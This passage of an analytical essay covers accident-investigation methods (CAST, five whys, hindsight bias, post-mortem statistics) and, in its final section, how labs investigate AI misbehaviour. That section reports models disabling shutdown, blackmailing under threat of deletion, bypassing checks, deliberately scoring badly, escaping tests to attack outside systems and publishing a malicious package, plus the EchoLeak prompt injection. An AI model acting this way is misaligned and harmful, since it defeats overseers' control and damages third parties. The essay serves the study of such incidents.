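Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks that methods based on chains of failures miss many modern accidents. Her model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes a loop in which a controller acts on a process and uses feedback to maintain a "process model", its picture of the process's current state. The controller might be a person, a program, a manager or a regulator. An accident happens when the controls fail to enforce a safety constraint, such as a reactor's maximum pressure. Often they fail because feedback was missing, late or wrong and the process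 model no longer matched reality.

Leveson's main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor by warming it with liquid ethylbenzene, which unexpectedly reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. A protection system closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, as its designers intended, but this also trapped the gas. The reactor burst even though no protective device had failed.

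The operators had raised the heat because they thought the reactor was starting too slowly, and their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.

CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is the method for applying STAMP to an accident. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* sets out the steps:

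1. Name the hazard and the constraint that should have prevented it.
2. Examine the physical events, including unsafe interactions between parts that were all working.
3. For whoever or whatever was directly in control, record its responsibilities, its unsafe actions, its mistaken beliefs and the circumstances that made them reasonable.
4. Do the same for the next level up, adding controllers until they explain why the controls below them were inadequate.

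The course applies these steps to Comair Flight 5191, which in 2006 took off from a runway that was too short. Nothing was wrong with the aircraft. The crew believed they were on the longer runway, partly because construction had changed the taxi route and their chart did not show the new one. The airport had faxed a notice to the airline, but the airline did not include it in the crew's papers. In the control tower, one tired controller was doing two jobs. The air traffic organisation had told the tower to use two people, but only verbally, and the tower treated this as a preference.

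For GitLab, the constraint might be that the company must always be able to restore its customers' data. Part of the analysis would look like this:

| Controller | Responsibility | Mistaken belief or action | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Delete data only on the secondary | Believed the command was running on the secondary | A prompt that clearly identified the machine, and a useful message from the copying tool |
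| Backup program | Make a usable copy every day | Ran the wrong version | No way to report its failure except by email |
| Company | Make sure that the copies could be restored | Assumed that the other backup procedures were sufficient | Regular restore tests, with someone responsible for the results |

An investigator using CAST would then ask why nobody owned the backups and whether managers knew. GitLab's post-mortem does not explain either. The investigator might also look at an earlier outage, described in GitLab's *Database Outage on 2016/11/28 when project_authorizations had too much bloat* (2016), in which engineers logged straight into the primary database to diagnose high load. Engineers had therefore worked by hand on the live database under pressure before.

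Entropic Thoughts' *Root Cause Analysis?* describes a software outage that a support team attributed to one root cause, two incompatible settings. The team guaranteed the customer that it would not happen again. Investigators using CAST would also ask why the software allowed the combination, why one slow component could block all the others, and why the company learned of the outage from the customer. Such an analysis takes longer and finds problems that nobody can fix, so the essay recommends studying fewer accidents in more depth.

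Finding more causes does not prove that a method prevents more accidents. Leveson's evidence concerns STPA, a method related to CAST that looks for hazards before an accident. In a 2022 comparison, experts examined a fertiliser plant with HAZOP, a standard review of how a process might deviate from its design. They proposed 436 actions but missed a valve requirement that contributed to a later hydrogen fire. A separate team, also unaware of the fire, analysed the same design with STPA, and Leveson concludes that HAZOP left significant gaps. The comparison covers one plant, does not test CAST, and was reported by Leveson, who invented STPA.

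### What each method would have GitLab fix

| Method | Where it stops | Main repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Five whys, on the outage | A careless process for handling abuse reports | Check reports before removing accounts |
| Five whys, on the recovery | Nobody responsible for testing backups | Appoint an owner and test restores |
| Fault tree | No archive of the change log, and copies that could fail together | Archive the log continuously and keep a separate copy |
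| Layered defences | Old, unnoticed holes in each backup | Repair each backup and its alerts |
| CAST | Missing feedback, from the engineer's screen up to the company's managers | Clearer prompts, alerts that reach people, and test results that go to someone with authority |

GitLab's list of 15 repairs includes something from nearly every row, and the work on abuse reports is almost an afterthought. The company chose to focus on recovery and on showing engineers which machine they were using. It decided against restricting dangerous commands, because that would prevent one kind of mistake but not disk corruption or the many other ways to lose data. This seems sensible, but GitLab could not have reached that decision by following the chain of whys that ended with the troll.

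### Is there such a thing as a root cause?

Cook calls the search for a root cause "fundamentally wrong". He argues that complex systems have many defences, so a disaster needs several failures at once. Each failure is necessary but not sufficient alone, so there are no grounds for calling one of them *the* cause. John Allspaw, whose essay on blameless reviews shaped software practice, took up the same idea in Kitchen Soap's *Each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012). He went further in Kitchen Soap's *The Infinite Hows (or, the Dangers Of The Five Whys)* (2014), arguing that investigators construct causes rather than find them, which implies that a root cause is just the point where someone stopped asking questions.

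Allspaw quotes Leveson's list of reasons why investigators stop looking for earlier causes. They may have reached an event that is familiar, that breaks a rule, or that is the first one anyone feels able to fix. They may be unable to go further back, which often happens when they reach a person, because it is hard to trace causes through someone's mind. Or they may have found a politically acceptable answer when the next one would embarrass the organisation.

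Allspaw also objects to the word "why". In his example, a server failed because an engineer used it wrongly, the engineer lacked training, and the manager did not believe in training. Each answer closes off other questions, and the chain ends with a judgement about someone's character. He would instead ask how the engineer went about the work, what made the code seem safe and how much time pressure there was. He suggests testing the five whys by looking for the root cause of a day when nothing went wrong. Such a day has countless causes, and he sees no reason a failure should have only one.

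The method investigators use can also influence which causes they find. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel calls this "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find". He, Jonas Lundberg and Carl Rollenhagen examined eight manuals for accident investigators and found that all eight relied on complex linear models, in which an accident results from a sequence of events combined with hidden weaknesses. The causes investigators found reflected the model's assumptions and then became the list of things to fix. An industry can keep the same assumptions for a long time. Sweden's nuclear industry had used the same method since the 1990s when Hollnagel and Speziali (2008) surveyed the alternatives for the country's nuclear regulator in *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods*. Reiman and Rollenhagen add that even a major accident may not disprove a theory of safety, because people reinterpret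 the accident afterwards to fit the theory.

*The Complexity of Failure* (Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr, 2011) concludes that an investigation cannot produce the one "true story" of an accident. Some accounts can still be better than others. For example, an account of the GitLab incident that ignored the rejected emails would be worse than one that included them.

Professional root-cause analysts defended their work in the comments on Allspaw's 2014 essay. Bill Wilson replied that causes still exist in complex systems but are harder to trace, and that good analysts had long ago stopped treating human error as a root cause. Allspaw answered that he was criticising the oversimplified view of causation he saw in software, so the two disagreed less than it first appeared. Another reader pointed out that "how" questions can turn into blame as easily as "why" questions. A third noted that a company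 can't fix everything and must choose what to fix, and Allspaw agreed.

That last point is the best reason to keep the idea. According to US Department of Energy guidance quoted in a textbook on Perlego, organisations investigate causes to find corrective actions that will prevent a recurrence. For that purpose, an investigator can reasonably stop at a factor that the organisation can change and whose removal would prevent a wide range of similar failures. "Nobody was responsible for testing the backups" is a good place to stop, because regular tests would have exposed the outdated program and would also catch faults nobody has thought of yet. The troll is a poor place to stop, because better handling of abuse reports would remove only one of many sources of load.

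Many companies have the opposite problem and stop investigating too early. *Addressing the Problems of Root Cause Analysis* (Embrey and Henderson, 2004) cites a survey of British industry in which only a small proportion of companies addressed underlying causes systematically. Telling such companies to look for a root cause may at least get them past the first human error. The danger, as Leveson argues, is that "something we can fix" comes to mean "something that embarrasses nobody". A post-mortem can guard against this by listing the other contributing factors and explaining why the investigation stopped where it did. The root cause is then a decision about what to repair, which is compatible with Cook's argument about how accidents happen.

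### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Investigators already know the result when they use any of these methods. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 paper, reports three experiments that showed how much this knowledge matters. In the best-known task, described in the online essay *Hindsight bias*, students read about a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group did not know how the conflict ended. The other four groups were each told that a different outcome had happened.

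Students who were told no outcome put the chance of a British victory at about 34% on average, while those told that the British had won put it at about 57%. The figures for a Gurkha victory were 21% and 38%, so falsely reporting that the Gurkhas had won had a similar effect. The students also changed their minds about which facts in the story were relevant, and most did not notice that the outcome had influenced them. In the other two experiments, people who knew the outcome overestimated how likely they would have thought it without that knowledge, and how likely other people had thought it.

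Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) reproduced the second experiment with 890 participants, but Seda and colleagues (2025) reported low replicability. There is broader evidence for hindsight bias, though. In 2004 Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies of it and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, which is small to moderate. Investigators can expect hindsight to distort their judgement, but perhaps not as much as in the Gurkha story.

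Hindsight bias changes how likely an outcome seems to have been, while outcome bias changes how good the decision behind it seems. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated outcome bias in five studies published in 1988. In the first, 20 students rated decisions such as a doctor's choice to perform a heart bypass that kills 8% of patients. The students had all the information that the doctor had, but they rated the thinking behind the same decision as better in versions of the case where the patient survived. In the later studies, participants who were asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but their own ratings were affected. Sriraj Aiyer and colleagues repeated the first study in 2023 with 692 people and found a fairly large effect of 0.77 standard deviations.

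Knowing the outcome biases even experts' judgement. In 1991 Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in a set of real cases, after changing some of the outcomes. When the injury was changed from temporary to permanent, the proportion who rated the care as appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. Post-mortems are particularly prone to this bias because organisations usually hold them only after bad outcomes. If GitLab's engineer had typed the same command on the intended machine, nobody would have examined how he or she checked which machine it was.

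### "Had they done X, it would not have happened"

GitLab would probably have lost no data that evening if the engineer had checked the machine's name. Investigators often test a possible cause this way, by imagining that it was absent while everything else stayed the same and asking whether the accident would still have happened. The test is useful, but when it relies on a single case it supports much less than people tend to conclude.

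Too many factors pass this test. GitLab might also have kept its data if the copying tool had displayed a clearer message, if the colleague who understood the tool had been available, or if the troll had left GitLab alone. The test gives no reason to rank the engineer's check above these.

Investigators also have to guess what would have happened if a given failure had not occurred. For example, a working daily backup might have preserved less of GitLab's data than the copy GitLab actually used. That copy was six hours old, while a daily backup can be up to 24 hours old, depending on when it last ran. A working backup would probably have helped more with the length of the outage than with the lost data.

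The test can also miss real causes. Spam and the account-removal job loaded the database at the same time. If either alone would have been enough to stop replication, removing only one would not have prevented the failure, and the test would rule out both as causes.

One accident cannot show how often a condition leads to harm. GitLab's engineers discovered during the repair that a limit on database connections was far too high, yet it had caused no trouble for almost a year. Suppose engineers skip checking the server's name in 500 repairs and check it in another 500, and each group deletes the wrong data once. The check would then have made no difference to the accident rate, but investigators reviewing the accident in the first group would still blame the missing check. To learn whether the check works, they also need data on the repairs where nothing went wrong. A lab can sometimes get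 such a comparison by rerunning a model many times with one condition changed, which GitLab could not do with its database repair.

*They Should Have …*, a chapter from Sidney Dekker's guide to human error, warns that phrases such as "they failed to" and "if only they had" create an illusion of explanation. They describe something that did not happen and leave out why the actual decision made sense. Such phrases can still suggest repairs. "Had the prompt shown the machine's name more clearly" is a reasonable argument for changing the prompt, which takes little work and is unlikely to do harm, but a poor one for a change that is disruptive or takes a lot of work.

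### Reducing the bias

Warning people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it, as Fischhoff found in a later study. Asking them to explain the alternatives works better. In 1988 Hal Arkes and colleagues gave 194 neuropsychologists a patient's history and asked them to estimate the probability of three diagnoses. Among those who had been told which diagnosis was correct, fewer showed the bias if they first had to write down a reason why each of the three might be right. For GitLab, this would mean listing the evidence available at 23:30 that the command was running on the secondary, and the evidence that it was not.

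Most other advice rests on argument and experience, and it is hard to say how much bias it removes from a real post-mortem. Allspaw recommends asking people for their story before showing them any logs, then repeating it back to them and asking what they saw and expected at each important moment. MIT OpenCourseWare suggests asking about conflicting goals and unwritten rules, and distinguishing information that was available from information a person could have noticed. Adaptive Capacity Labs cautions against phrases such as "insufficient monitoring", which judge people against a standard that someone may have defined only after the accident.

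Notes written during an incident are especially valuable because the people writing them did not yet know how it would end. GitLab's engineers kept such notes in a document they made public while still trying to recover lost data.

A more demanding approach is to hide the outcome. An investigator could give engineers from another team the same screens and messages their colleague had, stop just before the deletion and ask what they would do next. If several of them would also have deleted the directory, the accident is much harder to blame on one person's carelessness. The test works only with people who haven't yet heard what happened, so the investigator has to run it early.

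## What do large collections of post-mortems show?

Comparing hundreds of post-mortems can reveal conditions that recur across accidents, which a single one can't show. Researchers usually do this by coding, which means they read each account, assign it to categories such as "configuration" or "network", and count the accounts in each category.

Some of the largest collections come from inside Google and Microsoft. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* tallies seven years of its own post-mortems. *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) covers severe failures of Microsoft's chat and meeting service, Teams, and slides of the same title by Satarin (2023) give the study's percentages. *AutoARTS* (Dogga, Bansal and colleagues) covers 468 services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Two more Microsoft studies deal with AI: *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents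 in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) and *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025). Inference means running a trained model to answer requests.

Outside researchers have to rely on what companies and the press make public. *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) draws on news and post-mortems about 32 services, including Gmail and Netflix. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) uses the status pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI. *What Went Right and What Went Wrong* (Washburn, Sathiyanarayanan and colleagues, 2016) is based on project retrospectives by video-game developers.

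| Study | Sample | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Thousands of post-mortems, 2010–2017 | Trigger and root cause, as entered in a standard template |
| Gunawi and colleagues | 597 outages, 2009–2015, from 1,247 articles and reports | At least four authors reviewed each outage, which could have several causes |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 152 severe Teams incidents | One root cause each |
| Dogga and colleagues | 2,051 high-impact Azure incidents since 2020 | Two to four analysts recorded every contributing factor |
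| Chen and colleagues | Microsoft's generative AI incidents, June 2020 to February 2024, exact numbers withheld | Two coders chose the most prominent category |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | 156 severe incidents, April to June 2025 | Five engineers chose the cause named earliest in the summary |
| Chu and colleagues | 537 incident reports, 2021–2024 | Times and stages of recovery, not causes |
| Washburn and colleagues | 155 game post-mortems from the website Gamasutra | Features of each project, linked to good and bad experiences |

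### Recent changes

At Google, 37% of outages began with a "binary push", the release of a new version of a program, and another 31% with a configuration change. Changes in users' behaviour set off 9%, and hardware 2%. About two-thirds of outages therefore followed a change Google had just made. The fictional Shakespeare outage, which began with a surge of visitors, was a less common kind.

Other collections show the same pattern, with lower figures. In the study by Gunawi and colleagues, upgrades were the most common known cause, narrowly ahead of network failures and bugs. They contributed to 54 of the 242 outages with a known cause (22%), but made up only 16% of all the causes recorded because an outage could have several. On Azure, bugs in code changes contributed to 25% of incidents, and latent bugs, which were already in the code but unnoticed, contributed to 7%. On Teams, engineers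 ended 22% of incidents by undoing a change.

Google's figure is higher partly because its template asks for the trigger and the root cause separately. Someone classifying incidents who can record only one cause might put the same faulty release under bugs, configuration or deployment. Estimates of how many failures come from software bugs vary for similar reasons. Google attributes 41% of its outages to "software". *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (Liu and colleagues, 2019) attributes about 40% of severe Azure incidents over six months to bugs, and the figure for Teams is 27%. Gunawi and colleagues counted a bug only if a report explicitly mentioned one, so bugs made up only 15% of their recorded causes.

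These figures can't be used to work out how risky a change is, because the collections leave out changes that went well. If a company made 10,000 changes a year and 68 of them led to outages, more than 99% of its changes would have caused no outage.

Engineers also tend to end an incident without repairing its cause. In Microsoft's AI services, code bugs caused 21.5% of severe incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6% of all severe incidents by fixing code. Undoing a release or moving traffic elsewhere is quicker, and the lasting repair can be made later. On Teams, 79% of incidents ended without a fix to code or configuration. *Towards Highly Reliable Services with AIOps*, by Wang, Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft, applies this figure only to incidents that began with a code or configuration bug, but Satarin's breakdown shows that it covers all the incidents.

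### Late detection

Problems with detection contributed to 61% of the Azure incidents, more than any other type of factor. In 34%, a needed alert did not exist. On Teams, monitoring worked correctly in 52% of incidents, and in 17% there was either no monitor or too little data for one to use. Gunawi and colleagues describe outages that began with undetected memory leaks, expiring security certificates and an unmonitored surge in login requests, though they do not count such cases. Late detection is one of the more consistent findings, since it appears both in Microsoft's internal records and in public reports about many companies.

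How common alerting problems appear depends on the coding rules. Ranganathan and colleagues allowed one cause per incident and put missing or badly set alerts under "operational failures", a category that holds only 4% of their sample, although automatic monitoring did not catch 26% of the same incidents. Dogga and colleagues recorded an average of 3.6 factors per incident, so they could list a missing alert alongside the bug it would have revealed. Hindsight may inflate their figure for missing alerts, because reviewers who know what failed can nearly always think of an alert that would have caught it sooner.

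The collections show much less about warnings that people received and ignored. Azure's ten most common factors include several kinds of missing signal, but not signals that engineers saw and ignored. Engineers might ignore warnings partly because of false alarms, which made up 11.0% of the incidents that monitors raised in Microsoft's AI services, compared with 3.8% in its other services. Ignored warnings are embarrassing to record, so these tallies can't show how often companies fail to act on them.

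### Backups that also fail

Cloud companies duplicate their machines, power supplies and data centres so that no single failure can stop a service. Gunawi and colleagues studied why outages happened anyway. For duplication to help, the system has to detect the fault, switch over correctly and have a backup that works, and they found failures in all three. In some outages, the backup generators did not start. In others, a main network switch and its backup failed together, or both copies of a system had the same bug.

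Recovery can also make an outage worse. In one case, an automatic response to a configuration error overwhelmed a group of databases with queries, and the programs sending the queries then kept retrying. Users can overload a service too, when they all reconnect at once after it returns.

This evidence consists mostly of examples and shows little about how reliable backups are in general. A backup that takes over smoothly prevents the outage, so it never appears in a collection of outages.

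Other studies give partial support. A single point of failure contributed to 8% of the Azure incidents, and a problem in something the service depended on contributed to 37%. Chu and colleagues found that when one of Anthropic's three services had an outage, each of the others had one on the same day more than 80% of the time. OpenAI's services were better separated. Its API, which lets other software use its models, had an outage on 49% of the days when ChatGPT had one. Chu and colleagues saw no correlation between different companies' outages, and suggested that customers could use one company's service as a backup for another's.

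### AI services

Most of the incidents in Microsoft's AI services were familiar kinds of failure. Chen and colleagues sorted the severe ones by their main symptom: slow or failing service (49.8%), failed deployments (35.7%) and invalid output (14.5%). Invalid output includes poor answers and errors by content filters, which let harmful text through or blocked harmless text. Infrastructure was the most common cause, at 27.2%, followed by configuration (24.5%), code bugs (21.5%), customers' incorrect use of the service (14.1%) and operators' errors (12.7%).

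Diagnosis was often difficult because one symptom could have several causes. An unexpected answer might come from faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a bug or the customer's own request. People rather than monitors reported 38.3% of AI incidents, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. AI incidents also took longer to bring under control, averaging 1.12 "time units" against 0.65 for the other services. The study omits the real times and incident counts because of company policy. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, which may explain some of the difference.

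Ranganathan and colleagues studied a later period and got a very different list of causes. They attributed 60% of incidents to the inference engine, the software that loads a model and runs requests through it. The most common engine failures were requests timing out and machines running out of resources. Chen and colleagues had no such category and might have filed some of these incidents under infrastructure or configuration. Monitors missed 26% of incidents, a smaller share than Chen and colleagues found, but the two samples differ in severity and the services they cover, so this is weak evidence that detection improved.

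Neither study has a category for a model that acts against its instructions while the service around it works normally. Both studies are useful for running AI as a cloud service, but a lab that wants to know how often its agents misbehave will learn little from them.

### Average repair time

Companies often summarise their incidents by mean time to repair, also called mean time to resolve. Dark Reading's *Why Mean Time to Repair Is Not Always A Useful Security Metric* traces the measure to manufacturing, where it meant the average time to fix a broken physical part.

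The main case against using average incident length for software comes from the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), which collects public incident reports. The first VOID report drew on 1,803 reports from 598 organisations, according to ITOps Times. The second, in 2022, covered nearly 10,000 incidents, according to Verica, the software company that started the database. Nash (2022), in *Tales from the VOID*, argued that the average is unreliable. Most incidents are fairly short, but a few are so long that they largely determine the average.

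Suppose a service has 20 one-hour incidents and one 48-hour incident in a year. The average is 68 ÷ 21, or about 3.2 hours. If the next year has 20 one-hour incidents and no long one, the average drops to one hour, even though the engineers are no faster at handling ordinary failures.

The status-page data show the same problem. ChatGPT's incidents took 3.64 hours to resolve on average, but the median was 1.32 hours. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. OpenAI's API recovered faster than Anthropic's by the mean (2.56 hours against 2.81) but more slowly by the median (1.23 hours against 0.77).

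The measured length of an outage also depends on when it is counted as starting. On 10 April 2024, users' complaints about ChatGPT had climbed to an abnormal level by about 17:30, but Chu and colleagues count the outage from 17:56, when OpenAI said it was investigating. This method makes a company that is slow to acknowledge a problem seem to fix it faster.

*Measuring Incidents* accepts that the mean is misleading and suggests using the median instead, while looking at the most extreme cases separately. VOID's researchers go further and, according to InfoQ, recommend that companies track service-level objectives, which are targets for how reliably a service should work, or the effort needed to coordinate the response. The median seems good enough for describing how long a typical outage lasts, but it doesn't reliably show whether a team is improving, because it depends on both the team's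 skill and the difficulty of the failures that happened to occur.

### What the collections leave out

Companies decide which failures to explain in public, and they explain few of them. Only 6.15% of the reports that Chu and colleagues collected included a post-mortem. OpenAI had published 29 post-mortems and Anthropic two. Gunawi and colleagues could find no cause for 355 of the 597 outages they studied, and could find the fix for only 24%. Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis* (2019) found that cloud providers usually said little or nothing about their failures and sometimes did not admit to them.

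Companies that disclose the most outages can look the least reliable. One social network in the study by Gunawi and colleagues averaged 23 outages a year, far more than the other services, largely because it announced so many itself. Outages at popular services also get more news coverage. Gunawi and colleagues therefore warned readers not to use their data to rank companies, and hid the services' names in the figures on downtime.

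Users' complaints offer a partial check on what companies disclose, since they can show that something went wrong but rarely why. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* describes an analysis that counted the days on which an AI service in the United States drew more than ten times its usual number of complaints. Four major AI apps had six such days between them in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Anthropic's Claude.

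Internal collections avoid the problem of publicity but are also selective. Google's tally includes only events for which someone wrote a post-mortem. The Teams study left out about 35% of incidents because their post-mortems were incomplete, and teams too busy to finish a review may well have different problems from those that finish. The Microsoft studies of causes also concentrate on severe incidents. Near misses are scarce in the public record as well. InfoQ notes that VOID contains few, though they can be especially informative because nobody was under pressure to restore service.

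Game post-mortems probably leave out cancelled games, because managers or senior developers often write them just after a game's release. Washburn and colleagues drew best practices and pitfalls from what developers said had gone right and wrong. Their findings show what developers credit or blame, but a practice that successful teams praise may be just as common in projects that never finished.

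Editors can influence the results too. Coding Horror's *Game Development Postmortems* quotes guidelines in which editors ask whether the schedule slipped, whether the lead programmer quit and whether marketing misled the public. The editors also warn that they will reject articles that gloss over what went wrong. This encourages honesty, but if authors work through these questions, a count of their complaints will partly reflect what the editors asked about.

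### Whose account of the cause?

Coders normally work from what the people involved wrote, so they also adopt those people's view of the cause. Ranganathan and colleagues record the cause that appears earliest in the summary, so the writer's choice of opening sentence directly affects the statistics.

The cause labels in post-mortems are often wrong, even by the company's own categories. Dogga and colleagues checked 1,241 Azure post-mortems and judged 29% of the cause labels to be incorrect. In a much larger sample from across Microsoft, about 20% of incidents were labelled "Other", which doesn't identify a cause.

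A correct label can still leave out most of what happened. One Azure service failed when a single customer sent it 60 times the load it could handle, and the post-mortem's author labelled the cause "Service – Load Threshold". Dogga and colleagues found that neither the customer nor the service had limited the requests, that failed requests did not release the resources they had taken, and that no monitor checked for early symptoms. The team also lost access to its performance data, which it kept on the failed service. Limiting requests or fixing the resource leak might have been enough to prevent the outage, but a tally of single causes would record only a load problem.

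Coders can agree closely and still be wrong, because two people who apply the same rule to the same misleading summary will agree perfectly. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Ranganathan and colleagues reported 0.89, and Chen and colleagues between 0.89 and 0.93. Chen and colleagues coded in several rounds and kept the one with the highest agreement, which makes their figures look better than a single attempt would.

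A low count of human errors can be hard to interpret. Gunawi and colleagues recorded human error in 14 of the 242 outages with a known cause, or about 6%. Automation may have removed many opportunities for mistakes, but report writers may also have described mistakes as configuration problems, perhaps to avoid blaming a colleague. VOID's researchers warn that the opposite can also happen, because when a report reduces an incident to one cause, that cause tends to be "operator error". The public tallies do not show whether human error is more often underreported or overreported.

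Dogga and colleagues dealt with some of these problems by recording every factor and questioning the engineers, but this took more than four person-years. They also used the post-mortems their analysts had already coded to build a program that suggests labels. *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports* (2026) explores the use of language models for similar work. Such tools could make it practical to read far larger collections, but they cannot recover a cause missing from the post-mortem.

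## How can a lab find out why a model misbehaved?

Unlike GitLab, an AI lab can rerun the decision that went wrong. If it has kept the transcript and the weights, it can restart the model just before the bad action and run it many times, then change one detail and see whether the rate of misbehaviour changes. It can also search the training that produced the model, or repeat part of that training with something added or left out.

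| Method | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the transcript and chain of thought | What the model did, and what reasons it wrote down | Whether those reasons caused the action |
| Questioning the model partway through | Whether it can state that an action is harmful or forbidden | Whether that knowledge played any part when it acted |
| Replaying from a saved point | How often the behaviour follows from that point | How often the model would get to that point |
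| Replaying with one feature changed | Whether the feature raises or lowers the rate | Why training left the model sensitive to it |
| Comparing checkpoints (versions saved during training) | When a tendency grew or faded | Which part of the training was responsible |
| Searching the training data | Whether similar behaviour occurred in training, and how often | Whether those examples taught it to the model |
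| Retraining with something added or removed | Whether that part of the training changes the tendency | Whether it was the only cause, or the original one |

### What to look for and what records to keep

An investigator needs some idea of the possible causes before choosing what to change in a replay. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) sort these causes into three groups, drawing on the study of human error in fields such as aviation.

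- **System factors** stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data and feedback, the learning method, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects a model to its tools.
- **Contextual factors** belong to the occasion: how someone defined the task, which tools the agent had and what information reached it.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible faults in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. An agent adding payments to a website might overlook existing code, misunderstand what a subscription involves, build its own card form when a safer one is available, or leave out error handling.

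The first two groups give rise to the third, which is the most direct cause of the harm. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" only as a label for kinds of behaviour and do not assume that models think as people do.

The framework also shows which records help identify each kind of cause. A log of changes to the model helps only with system factors, and a tool's version and error history helps only with contextual ones, while the model's written reasoning and actions can help with all three groups. In EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant, hidden instructions in an email could lead the assistant to reveal private data. Without these records, Ezell and colleagues could use public information to suggest a factor in each group, but they could not tell whether the model had failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or had recognised them and complied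 anyway. The two errors would probably need different fixes.

They recommend that developers keep complete logs for a set period and extend it when an investigation begins. In 2025 Anthropic kept logs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements with some customers to store nothing.

METR took up the question of outside investigators on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into another company's systems. Its proposal, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, sets out what a thorough inquiry should answer and the access it might need. On root causes, The Decoder reports three questions:

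- Did particular reinforcement learning runs reinforce the misbehaviour?
- Did it emerge suddenly or unexpectedly?
- Would the developer's planned countermeasures reliably deal with the causes?

METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. Investigators would also need complete transcripts or working copies of the test environments, and interviews with staff. Running the models would help greatly in answering the third question. Answering the first two depends more on training records and on employees who remember what changed and when. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early investigations to establish the basic facts sooner.

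### Mistake or misalignment?

Suppose a company catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, perhaps while trying to make a program run faster, a filter that asks a person to approve destructive actions should be enough to prevent a repeat. If the model meant to escape monitoring, it would look for a way round the filter. The essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls the investigation that distinguishes these cases "model forensics". The essay defines a mistake as harm that a system causes without realising it, and misalignment as an action that a system takes despite knowing that it goes against the user's intent.

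The essay lists ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have more innocent explanations. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results after researchers inserted fake defamatory material about Anthropic. Its apparent deception came from treating the material as an attempt to hijack it, which its training had taught it to ignore. In another, models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, and stopped doing so once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority. In a third, models threatened with deletion during a test blackmailed people. Removing an instruction to consider what the situation meant for the model's ability to pursue its goals cut the blackmail rate of Claude Opus 4.1 from 86% to 18%. The researchers chose these cases to make a point, so the list does not show how often alarming behaviour is innocent.

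Their main example concerns Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. The task was to add an automatic check to a software library and then save a small file. The library already contained many errors that would fail the check, so the model had to either fix them all or break its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs, and its reasoning often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

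The researchers turned each explanation into a prediction. If the model was avoiding work, it should cheat less when there were fewer errors to fix, and its cheating did fall. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes advise leaving the errors alone when asked to consider the same situation as an outsider, but it never did. They then tested whether the model was hiding anything by letting it choose how widely a reviewer would look at its work. It was no more likely to choose a narrow review after cheating than after doing the job properly.

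They concluded that the laziness was real but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They admit that the last test may instead have failed because the model suspected it was being tested, found the choice confusing, or was willing to cut corners but not to cover it up. They also examined DeepSeek R1, which deliberately scored badly on a maths test. It had often interpreted a document about the consequences of scoring too well as an instruction to do badly.

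The line between mistake and misalignment is not always clear. In one of the essay's ten innocent cases, an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, took overly aggressive actions because its drive to finish the user's task outweighed the risks. By September 2026 Anthropic was calling much the same conduct "recklessness" and counting it as a form of misalignment. A model that pays no attention to a risk it could have recognised fits neither of the essay's definitions well.

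### Anthropic's search of its own tests

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests for similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published a week later, covers 141,006 evaluation runs. In six of them, a Claude model broke into the real systems of an outside organisation. Six in 141,006 is not a rate of misbehaviour, because only runs that reached the internet could go wrong in this way.

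The models were doing "capture the flag" exercises, in which they break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests, they did. The six runs made up three incidents:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, in four separate runs.
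- Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.
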